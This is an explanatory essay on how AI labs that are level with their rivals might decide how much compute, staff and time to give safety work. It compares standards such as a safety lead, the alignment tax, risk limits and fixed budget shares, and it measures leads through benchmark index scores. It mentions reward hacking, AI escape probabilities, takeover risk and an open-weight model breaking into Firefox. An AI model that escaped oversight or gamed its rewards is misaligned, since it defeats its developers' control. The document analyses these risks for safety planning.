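# How much compute, staff and time AI labs need for safety when none is clearly ahead

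## Why earlier plans asked for a project with a clear lead

Plans that researchers drew up around 2017 for building very advanced AI safely assumed that one project would be far enough ahead to slow down for safety work without losing its lead. Safety work includes alignment, which means building a system that pursues what its developers intend, and the testing and safeguards that matter when alignment is imperfect. It competes for limited chips, researchers and time with making models more capable and running them for customers. Several AI labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable general-purpose models, are now at the front and none is clearly ahead, so each needs another way to work out how much safety work it needs and how much it can do without falling behind.

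Suppose three labs have models of about equal ability, and one considers moving a tenth of its compute (its total chip time) to safety research. The lab might be able to do this without losing its place among the leaders, yet still fall far short of the compute needed to make its system safe. A tenth might also be ample for safety but cause the lab to fall behind.

### What a lab has to divide

A lab's compute has three main uses. Some runs finished models for customers, which brings in the revenue. Some goes to capability research, the experiments and training runs that make models more capable. The rest goes to safety research, and the lab's safety share is the fraction of its compute used for that research.

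That fraction depends on whether the total is all of the lab's compute or only its research compute. In an invented example, the lab uses 60 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers, 38 for capability research and 2 for safety research. Its safety share is 2% of all compute but 5% of research compute, and a lab that wants to look generous will quote the second figure. If the lab moves ten units from capability research to safety, the safety share rises to 12% of all compute, or 30% of research compute, and capability research shrinks by about a quarter. If we crudely assume that progress is proportional to compute, the lab then needs a little over 16 months for work that its rivals finish in 12. It could take the ten units from customers instead. That would leave capability research unchanged, but the lab would lose a sixth of the compute that earns the money for next year's chips.

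A lab's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to reach the lab's present capability. When three labs are level, that lead is zero, so a lab that makes the transfer falls behind from the first month. If a lab with a year's lead made the same transfer, its nearest rival would need nearly four years to catch up, on the same assumption. If the lab stopped capability research altogether, the rival would catch up in one year.

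Slack is broader than lead. It is the compute, staff and time that a lab can give to safety without falling below the lowest competitive position its directors will accept. A lab with no lead therefore still has slack if its directors would accept coming third, four months behind, while a lab six months ahead has almost none if its directors insist on keeping the whole lead.

The alignment tax is what a lab gives up by building a safe system instead of an equally capable one without the safety work. The lab may lose time, such as three more months of testing. It may also need more compute, if a second model has to check every answer, or end up with a system that does some tasks worse. Whether a lab can build a safe system depends on whether its slack covers this tax.

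### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

The older plans dealt with the problem by requiring a large lead at the outset. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists what a project would need before anyone could trust it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wrote the list in November 2017. MIRI published it nearly unedited in May 2022, so its view predates the present competition.

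The first dimension, trustworthy command, means that everyone in the chain of authority understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical managers will not object if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. Research closure is the ability to keep discoveries inside the project. Strong operational security keeps outsiders from stealing the code. A commitment to the common good covers people alive now as well as the long-run future, and includes enough moral humility not to rush into every idea that sounds good. (*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, explains command and the common good this way.) Alignment mindset is the technical staff's habit of looking for ways a system could fail and putting alignment ahead of other work. The sixth dimension, requisite resource levels, is the one that concerns compute,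 staff and time.

Yudkowsky requires a project to have enough resources to compete at the frontier of AGI development, and also whatever mix of compute, skilled labour and unpublished insight would give it a lead of a year or more over less cautious projects. The first requirement excludes most developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. All three labs in the example would meet the first requirement but not the second.

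This requirement is for a lead over rivals, so a lab can double its spending and come no closer to meeting it if its rivals double theirs. It also doesn't specify what share of its resources a project should devote to safety. A project could have the year's lead and waste it, which is why Yudkowsky required the other dimensions too. Two of them also protect the lead, since an insight gives a project no advantage once a rival has read or stolen it.

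Yudkowsky asked for a year's lead only over "less cautious" projects. Three level labs would arguably meet this requirement together if they were all careful, each had good grounds to believe the other two were careful, and all were a year ahead of every careless lab. In 2017 this was hypothetical. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) stated that it knew of no project that met all the conditions.

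### From a pivotal act to a year's lead

In the same appeal, MIRI explained this demand by reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. For the long-run future to go well, humanity needs a stable period in which to decide what it wants without time pressure. That period cannot begin while any of several groups might cause a catastrophe with AGI, so something has to end the danger first. MIRI thought a new technology would most likely do this, and that a limited AGI, directed to a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, would most likely develop that technology. Building and aligning this limited AGI would require a project that met the conditions above, with a lead large enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.

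Bensinger later clarified that this described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well, not MIRI's own plan to build AGI, as some readers had thought. MIRI wanted as much alignment work as possible on a system with as few capabilities as the task allowed, because each further capability is another thing to align. Bensinger also corrected readers who thought that a limited system justified limited safety work.

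Writers on alignment call the step that ends the danger a pivotal act. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment theory, defines the term broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and reserves it for events that change the whole situation. Curing cancer would not qualify, because the world's AI projects would carry on as before. One example is a limited AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. They would get through about 190 years of alignment research in a week, while other AGI projects moved forward by a week. The example most relevant to leads is an AI that its operators use to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising anywhere. In that narrower sense, a pivotal act is a single action by which the first project with advanced AI stops others from building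 dangerous systems.

Any rival can spoil the act by finishing first, and the careful project expects to be slow. Yudkowsky (2017) estimated the delay in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One takes every possible shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He proposed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time (time taken by steps that must happen one after another) or two years more, whichever is less.

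The extra time would go to the additional work he lists. Some of it needs more compute, such as running a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. Some needs more staff, such as programmers to examine the system's internal reasoning while others ask it what results it expects from its actions. But if a person must approve every major step the system takes, more chips won't make the work go faster than that person can review it.

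The 50% figure is a proposition Yudkowsky offered for readers to accept or reject, not a measurement. He supported it with analogies to space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. These analogies make a substantial delay plausible, but they give little basis for choosing between 20%, 50% and 200% as the right figure for AI.

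Taken at face value, though, the figure can be used to check the demand for a one-year lead. Let T be the time a project would need to finish if it cut corners. A careful project needs at least 1.5T, or T plus two years if that is shorter. A reckless rival with similar resources that starts a year later finishes at T plus one year. The careful project therefore finishes first only if T is less than two years. If T is exactly two years, both finish together, and no time remains for the pivotal act. If T is four years or more, the careful project needs a lead of over two years. So "a year or more" is close to the minimum that Yudkowsky's own premises require, unless the contest is already nearly over.

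MIRI's appeal supports the same conclusion. MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI could not be aligned after the fact without years of delay, so it wanted developers to start with designs that are easy to understand and align. A one-year lead would be enough only for a project that had chosen such a design. MIRI's research was meant to help developers choose one. MIRI (2024) recounts that its leaders lost enough hope in the research they had begun in 2017 that they stopped making it their main effort. Alignable designs may still be achievable, but a lab cannot simply assume that it has one.

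The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) said in *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, a talk at a conference that MIRI's appeal cites on this point, that the size of the leading developer's lead depends on how openly developers share their work. He suggested that the nearest follower would be a couple of years behind if developers keep their work to themselves, a few months behind if they share a good deal, and level with the leader if they share everything. He put question marks after the first two estimates. On these guesses, a year's lead would require developers to be fairly secretive. Bostrom also saw an advantage in a narrow lead, which makes it harder for a small group to keep all the benefits of AI for itself.

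### What remains without the pivotal act

Bostrom then named three conditions under which a vanishing gap would mean "doom", the word he used on his slide. Safety might require significant extra work after the AI is complete. Operating the AI safely might at first significantly reduce its performance. Or the world might be "vulnerable", meaning that at some level of technology any small competent group could destroy it, whatever everyone else did.

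Only the last of these calls for something like a pivotal act. If any group with the technology can destroy the world, care by the first project is not enough, because a later one may be careless. Yudkowsky came to think that even good coordination among the leaders would fail for this reason, arguing in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation from September 2021, that a handful of cooperating projects could do nothing to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". On that view, a lead is useful mainly because it gives the leading project time for an act that stops everyone else. If no such act is available, a longer lead only delays the disaster.

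Others accept the goal but reject the method. The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many institutions acting together could bring about the same result without any one of them carrying out a decisive act. It concedes that this would require solving many coordination problems, and that humanity may not solve them. It favors trying because a lab that plans to do everything alone worsens relations with other labs and with militaries. This argument seems right, if incomplete, because a rival that learns of such a plan has a strong reason to hurry. If the work can be spread across institutions, no project needs to be a year ahead of the others.

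Bostrom's first two conditions apply even to a lab that never intends to use a pivotal act to stop others. Both are forms of the alignment tax, one in delay and the other in performance. If a finished system needs six more months of safety work and the nearest rival is a month behind, a lab that waits will be overtaken unless the rival waits too. More staff and chips can shorten the work that is done in parallel. The time for steps that must be done in order has to come from a lead, a delay that rivals share, or the lab's willingness to fall behind.

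The sources differ most on how much serial time that is. MIRI spoke of years for a badly chosen design. Bostrom has since moved towards much shorter periods, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, an account of his later work. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and then to reach diminishing returns quickly. For many scenarios he therefore favours a brief pause before deployment, perhaps of weeks to months. Three evenly matched labs might manage a pause of weeks, but they could not manage one of years without some agreement. The sources disagree about whether the hard problems will appear early in testing and can be solved in a short burst of work, and neither Bostrom's model nor Yudkowsky's analogies can settle that.

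A lab that is level with its rivals could also try to meet the old requirement by building a lead. But it would have to do so through capability research, which competes with safety for research compute more than any other use does. In January 2017, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI lab DeepMind, warned of a "harmful race to the finish" in which "safety gets cut". Allan Dafoe, then at Yale and Oxford, used the remark in a talk to introduce the problem of corner-cutting. The lab with 38 units in capability research cannot give up ten of them and also pull a year ahead of two equals, unless the other two slow down or it finds an advantage that doesn't come from more compute.

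## Deciding what the resources have to be enough for

A lab that uses 2 of its 100 units of compute for safety research may be using far too little or roughly the right amount, depending on what the research has to achieve. Two board members who agree on every fact about the lab can still disagree about its budget if one wants it to finish alignment before a rival catches up and the other only wants to know whether the next unit of compute would lower the risk. Other people want safe systems to cost so little extra that every lab will build them, the chance of disaster to stay below a stated limit, or a fixed share of every lab's research budget to go to safety. These five standards lead to very different budgets, and a lab can meet some while failing the rest.

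### Finishing alignment before a rival catches up

The 2017 demand for a year's lead was a version of this standard, but the right figure doesn't have to be one year. A lab has enough resources if the time it needs to align a system, once it is able to build it, is no longer than its lead. When labs are level, that lead is close to zero, so a lab meets the standard only if alignment takes almost no extra time or its rivals also wait.

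Nobody knows how long A is, because it depends on how hard alignment is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a graph of different levels of difficulty by the researcher Chris Olah. At the easy end, A would be short, because developers would only have to train away problems in behaviour that they can readily detect, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. If tests don't reveal the serious problems, A could be decades, and doubling the budget might not halve it.

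One recent plan suggests how large the requirement could be. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that a group of forecasters offers as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments slow development so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two countries would use the time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AIs about as able as the greatest human minds, hold them in guarded data centres and put billions of them to work on alignment. He expects them to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. A lab with a thousand human researchers would need ten million years to do ten billion researcher-years, so on this view the work is out of reach until AIs can do most of it. Alexander says this stage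 would last about ten years, but in the scenario the AIs are trusted by around 2040, which leaves closer to five.

He also explains why the group doesn't want to wait indefinitely. Agreements between rivals break down, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The forecasters think inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a government using those chips in secret would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so small groups could eventually train dangerous systems on university hardware. Waiting also prolongs risks, such as nuclear war, that safe AI might reduce. A therefore also has to fit within the life of the agreement, which the group estimates from its own models and a few arms treaties.

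The main weakness of this standard for a board is that a lab can't tell in advance how much to set aside, and once rivals are close, it has a strong incentive to decide that alignment is finished.

### Making safe systems competitive

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a talk surveying alignment research that alignment methods should be competitive, so that a lab can use them without needing a lead. A method is competitive if a developer who uses it gives up little or nothing compared with one who doesn't. He reasoned that labs that skip an uncompetitive method will overtake a lab that uses it, so the method helps only if everyone agrees to use it.

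The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Alignment tax* describes two approaches that Christiano distinguishes. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing those that are already alignable. A lab that follows the second approach uses its safety resources early, on research that reduces the resources safety needs later.

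Suppose the safe version of a model needs a second, smaller model to check its answers, which adds 5% to the compute needed to serve customers. A lab that uses 60 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers would need 3 more, which its directors would probably approve. If the checker had to be as large as the model it checks, the lab would need 60 more. Even if it gave up all its research, it would still have to turn away a sixth of its customers. Research that reduces the extra compute from 60 units to 3 does more for the lab than a few months' lead would. If another lab publishes the method, the lab gets the same benefit without doing the research. This standard therefore doesn't imply any particular safety share, and a lab that adopted other people's methods could meet it with a share of zero.

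*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* makes the optimistic case that if the alignment tax is low enough, most people developing AGI might adopt safe methods voluntarily, and humanity might survive without coordination. The essay offers two low-tax plans, though its author is not sure that they would work. Adoption by most developers may also not be enough. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the tax has to be low enough for the least willing developer, who may not accept any tax.

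The tax is unlikely to be zero, since people who supervise an AI will usually slow it down. A tax of 100% means that developers know how to build a dangerous system but not a safe one with the same abilities, however much they spend. Christiano's approach needs a tax near the low end of this range, and nobody has measured the tax for systems more capable than today's. Competing labs will readily adopt a method with a very low tax, even one that fails on the next generation of models, so its adoption doesn't show that it works.

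### Keeping the risk under a limit

A regulator could ignore the budget and ask the lab to show that its system is safe enough. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, want developers to carry this burden of proof, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. A developer would write a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and backs each claim with evidence that others could refute. Governments would set the limit on risk, have outside experts check the argument and hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false. *Affirmative safety* (2024) also proposes this approach for advanced AI and draws on risk management in other fields.

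Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to safely use AI systems that may be misaligned, put numbers on such a limit in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He takes it to mean that a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safeguards. He thinks some developers hope to do better, but that developers are pretty likely not to hold themselves to this standard because competitive pressure will make that much caution infeasible.

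The same limit applies to a lab in first place and a lab in fifth, but the resources needed to meet it depend on the system. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. A lab might therefore meet the limit this year with 2 units of compute and need 20 for its next model. If no amount of resources would be enough to meet the limit, the lab must not build or deploy the system.

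In principle, this is the most attractive of the five standards because it sets a limit on the harm itself. But a 1% chance is hard to measure. Current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one, because the model may do better in a slightly different setting. Bengio and colleagues conclude that such decisions need large safety margins.

A long safety argument makes it harder still. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* identifies eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on and argues that the plan fails if any one of them fails. If each condition were 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the plan would have about a 43% chance of working. To be 99% sure of the plan, Google would have to be almost 99.9% sure of each condition. Treating the conditions as independent is a simplification, and according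 to the essay, one of them can hold in any of several ways, which makes it more likely. Even so, nobody has such precise evidence about how future AIs will behave.

Limiting each lab's risk also doesn't limit the total risk across labs. If three labs each run a 1% risk of an escape in the same year, the chance of at least one escape is about 3%.

### Giving a fixed share of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues also called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Their paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, has 25 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kahneman. They noted that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and argued that the open problems need dedicated research because developers can't solve them just by training bigger models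 with more computing power.

The figure applies to research budgets, so the lab in the example would count its 40 units of research compute and leave out the 60 that serve customers. This treats compute as a stand-in for the whole budget. A third of 40 is a little over 13 units, so the lab would have to move about 11 units into safety, which would reduce capability research from 38 units to about 27. If progress is proportional to compute, the same crude assumption as before, the lab would need 17 months for work that its rivals finish in 12. If all three labs did the same, each would take 17 months and none would fall behind the others.

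The best argument for giving safety a fixed share of resources is that the share is the same for the leader and the lab in third place, so nobody has to measure a lead. An auditor could also check it from a lab's accounts without settling how hard alignment is, and staff who want more compute for safety would have a figure to cite.

But the paper justifies one-third by the stakes, not by an estimate of what the problems would cost to solve. It calls the figure comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, although if the other two-thirds all went to capability research, safety would get only half as much. Its list of problems is also broad, covering bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against misuse and getting models to behave predictably in new situations, as well as alignment. A lab would do some of this anyway, because customers don't want a model that behaves unpredictably,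 and it could get a good part of the way to one-third by relabelling that work.

The paper reports that investment in training the most capable models was tripling every year. If research budgets grew at that rate, a lab that always spent a third of its budget on safety would triple its spending on both safety and capabilities each year. That would be enough only if safety spending needs to grow in proportion to capabilities spending. A small lab could also spend a third of its budget on safety and still have too little for even one serious research programme, while building a system about as dangerous as its rivals'.

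### Reducing risk whatever the total

Redwood Research often assumes that a lab will meet none of these standards. Shlegeris imagines ten people who are seriously worried about misalignment, working at a company that claims to share their concern but does little about it. They have little political influence, so anything they introduce must use few resources and not get in their colleagues' way. He sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's compute budget.

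The replies to his post show how uncertain that figure is. One commenter expected such a company to have about a thousand researchers, so ten people would be 1% of the staff and, by that measure, get about 1% of the compute. He had argued for 3%, though, because some of what the team wanted would be useful to the company for other reasons. Another commenter lowered the 1% to about 0.3%, reasoning that safety work needs less compute than capability research and that the company would value it less, but he thought even 0.3% was enough for useful work. The lab in the example has 2% of its compute in safety research, below the highest of these guesses and above the others. All the figures are guesses about an imagined company.

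Shlegeris thinks ten people could substantially reduce the risk if they were really thoughtful, and that ten is much better than zero. Several commenters were less hopeful. One doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, and another thought almost anything useful would disrupt other people's work.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how such a team should choose. The developer will give up only so much for safety, so the team should pick the measures that reduce risk most relative to what the developer gives up for them. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its directors will give up 3 units of compute. One measure uses 1 unit and lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, a second uses 2 units and lowers it by 3, and a third uses 10 units and lowers it by 4. Choosing the first two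 is the best the team can do with 3 units, but it brings the risk down only to 5%, still far above a 1% limit.

How much a lab can do also depends on what governments and directors will support, and this is the main difference between AI 2040's alternative plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, lists them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Plan A, the agreement with China, needs the support of two governments and gives about ten extra years. Plan B needs a government that is willing to sabotage other countries' projects, and gives whatever time the sabotage gains. Under Plan C, a leading developer uses up its lead working on safety. Plan D is a race to superintelligence with no time set aside for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly on that path. Plan S is a complete shutdown. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and one of the forecasters behind AI 2040,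 had used the letters A to D for a similar set of plans in October 2025.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises AI 2040's detailed roadmap as a guide for a responsible company under Plan C. Three labs that are level can't follow that plan, because none of them has a lead to use up. Unless governments step in, they are in something close to Plan D, where the realistic budget is whatever a small team can get.

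Greenblatt thinks this is a reason to plan for such cases. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that people working on safety had focused too much on overly optimistic scenarios, when much of the risk is in the pessimistic ones. He doesn't expect Plan A to happen but thinks it is worth pushing for, partly because an incomplete or badly executed version would still help.

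Judging only by the margin sets no minimum, so a lab passes if its directors offer a tenth of a unit and the team spends it well. The reasoning can also support actions that look reckless. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a plan for an imaginary developer, Magma, whose only aim is to minimise the risk of a takeover by AIs or by people, even if that requires dangerous actions. A real lab could likewise argue that it should race because its rivals are worse, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it was sincere.

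### The case that no budget is enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, think no lab competing to build superintelligence can be adequate, however much it spends. One reason is Yudkowsky's argument that even several careful projects couldn't stop a careless one from finishing later. Another is their view that the alignment tax is effectively 100%, because no lab knows how to build a safe superintelligence with present methods, however much it spends. If so, a larger budget would help little, because the lab has nothing to spend it on that would work.

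Soares doesn't think the ten extra years of Plan A would solve this. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects that people working on alignment with the help of AIs would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would be to stop trying to reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that they would be unlikely to accept it. The plan's researcher-years don't help if most of them are spent developing wrong answers.

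MIRI therefore favours an international halt until researchers have good reason to be confident that development can resume safely, which might take decades. Its researchers accept that a halt would have serious drawbacks, but they think racing is worse. Under a halt, everyone would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and governments might misuse the powers they would need for enforcement.

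The usual reply is that refusing partial measures gives up real reductions in risk. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* names four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects that succeed commercially, and information security. It argues that any of them can improve the odds and that, for now, this is about as much of a plan as anyone needs. On this view, a lab that does nothing because it can't do enough makes a catastrophe more likely without gaining anything.

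The strength of this reply depends on the initial risk. Suppose each of three labs has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is about 51%. If one lab halves its own risk, that rises to about 58%, which is a large gain from one lab's effort. Now suppose each lab's risk is 95%, which is closer to what MIRI fears. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 0.01%, and if one lab halves its risk, it rises only to 0.13%, a gain about fifty times smaller. So people who think alignment is moderately hard are right, on their own assumptions, to value the work of a small team inside a lab, while on MIRI's assumptions almost all the value is in making a halt more likely.

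Partial measures could also affect whether governments shut development down. Soares thinks that an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to do so, and he therefore doesn't regard the attempt as "completely fatal". Safety work inside a lab might have the same effect if the lab publishes alarming results, but it might also reassure officials who would otherwise have acted. Neither side has much evidence about which effect is larger.

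### One lab judged by all five standards

Suppose the lab in the example has moved 12 units of research compute from capability research to safety, which now gets 14 of the lab's 40 units, or 35%. The lab is level with its rivals, and its alignment team thinks the next system will need two more years of work after the lab is able to build it. Safe versions of its current models cost 5% more to run, and its rivals have agreed to pay as much for the same safeguards. The lab estimates a 4% chance that its AIs escape in the first year, against a limit of 1%. Most of the 14 units support long-term research, and the lab has put off a safeguard that would use half a unit and lower the chance of escape to 3%.

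| Standard | What someone has to measure | The lab's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish alignment first | Time needed for alignment, and time until a rival catches up | Two years needed, no lead | Fails |
| Make safe systems competitive | Alignment tax, and the most that the least willing rival would pay | 5%, which its rivals also pay | Passes, for current models |
| Keep risk under a limit | Chance of the specified harm in a given period | 4% against a limit of 1% | Fails |
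| Give a fixed share | Safety share of the research budget | 35% against one-third | Passes |
| Reduce risk at the margin | Risk reduction per unit of cost for each available measure | Has put off a cheap and effective safeguard | Fails |

If the lab moves half a unit from long-term research to the safeguard, it will also pass the last test, provided no better use of the compute remains. Its safety share will still be 35%, and its estimated risk will still be three times the limit.

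## Measuring how far ahead a lab is and how much of that it can spend

A lab that plans to finish alignment before a rival catches up needs to know how long the rival would take. Nobody can observe this directly, but outsiders can roughly estimate it in months by comparing the test scores of the models each lab has released. It would be risky for the lab to spend all those months on safety, because rivals copy and steal, and because the scores are imprecise. The lab's spendable lead is the time that remains after allowing for these risks, and it may be zero for the labs now at the front.

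### Turning a gap in scores into months

A lab's lead in months is its best score on a broad index minus the rival's, divided by the number of points the best score gains in a year and multiplied by 12. The index has to be broad because any single test covers only a few skills and stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%.

Epoch AI builds such an index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from 41 standard tests, or benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is by comparing models run on several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rise at about 15 points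 a year from April 2024.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If scores grow by 14 points a year, a five-point lead is about 4.3 months. At 15 points a year it is four months, so the choice between these growth rates hardly matters.

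The errors in the scores matter much more. For the top models of summer 2026, Epoch's 90% intervals extended about three points on either side of the score, or two and a half months. If both November scores had independent errors of that size, the gap could be anywhere from under one point to about nine, or from three weeks to eight months. Both scores come from the same tests, so their errors are probably related, which would narrow the range.

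Epoch's newest method avoids some of this by estimating the chance that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A board should ask for these estimates before it asks how many months ahead the lab is, because a 72% chance of leading leaves a 28% chance of being behind.

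Even the 99% applies only to this index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, had the same two models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, tied on its own general index in September, with Astra costing about 40% as much to run. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results and can tune their models to particular tests. It runs its own evaluations to reduce the first problem. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticizes the new method on technical grounds. If that criticism is right, it probably affects the leading models' scores the most, because those models get the most perfect results.

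Then, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that it matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI. The formula had put Fable 5.2's lead at four months, but the lead lasted eight days. The formula assumes that a rival starts from its best public model and improves at the average pace. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-6.2 before Fable 5.2 came out, so it started much closer to Fable 5.2 than its best public model was.

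### How long labs stay in first place

Short leads have been normal since early 2024. GPT-4 had the top ECI score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Counting that change, first place changed 17 times up to June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from Epoch's figures. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 kept first place the longest, for just over three months.

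These figures count models, though, and a lab can replace its own model. By our count from Epoch's list of record scores, OpenAI did so in eight of the 17 changes, and the other nine moved first place to a different lab. From the release of Claude 3 Opus to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI held first place about 80% of the time, including seven months in a row in 2025. Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days.

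OpenAI was usually ahead, but that doesn't mean it had much time to use. In April 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, while the best Anthropic model on Epoch's list, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 155.9. The formula converts that gap to a lead of five months, but Anthropic passed OpenAI in 47 days. One reason is that Anthropic already had a better model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says the company gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview that April, and treats it as a large jump in capability. Mythos Preview isn't on Epoch's list, so OpenAI's lead over what Anthropic had built may never have been close to five months.

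### Open-weight models and China

A lab also has to watch developers further back, particularly those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. The two averages don't match well, because 8 points at 14 points a year is nearly seven months.

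Another way to measure a lag is to look up when the frontier first reached the follower's score. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first model to score at least that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, a little over four months earlier. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the leader when it came out, which the formula also converts to a little over four months. The two methods can agree for a single model, but for the group as a whole, four to seven months is a fairer summary than either figure alone.

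Yudkowsky worries that outsiders would soon follow any group of cooperating labs, and this lag gives a rough estimate of how soon. If the labs paused for more than a few months, someone else could release a model as good as the one they were holding back, and nobody could withdraw it. Open-weight models can already do damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which one of them, GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

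Estimates of the American lead over China are somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four months to 14. Kimi K3's four months would be at the bottom of that range.

In its paper, Anthropic estimates that American models are "at least several months ahead" and acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. It argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the government tightened controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese labs copying American models. Both measures would hold back companies that compete with Anthropic, which would also gain from a third policy it asks for, the promotion of American AI abroad. This interest is a better reason to doubt its forecast, which depends on the policies it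 wants, than its estimate of the present gap, which is no higher than Epoch's.

The case for the forecast is that China has far fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. One objection is that a sevenfold advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of only about seven months. Anthropic attributes the small lead to smuggled chips, rented data centres outside China and copying. If it is right, closing those routes would lengthen the lead. If Chinese researchers have instead learned to do more with fewer chips, stricter controls would achieve less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic responds that finding better methods also takes a lot of compute,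 because it requires many experiments.

Either way, a single lab can't use the national lead on its own. Anthropic could be two years ahead of every Chinese lab and still lose first place to OpenAI after pausing for a few weeks. A 12-month national lead would meet Yudkowsky's old demand for a year only if all the leading American labs slowed down together.

### Why a lab can't spend the whole lead

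Both cases in which a lead of months vanished in weeks involved work that the public scores didn't show. Labs use models internally before releasing them, and they offer some models only to selected customers. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported two days before Fable 5.2 came out that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing. The model may have been Fable 5.2 or something more advanced. OpenAI gives its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If the leader is keeping more back than its rival, the public gap understates its lead, but each lab can only guess what the other is keeping back.

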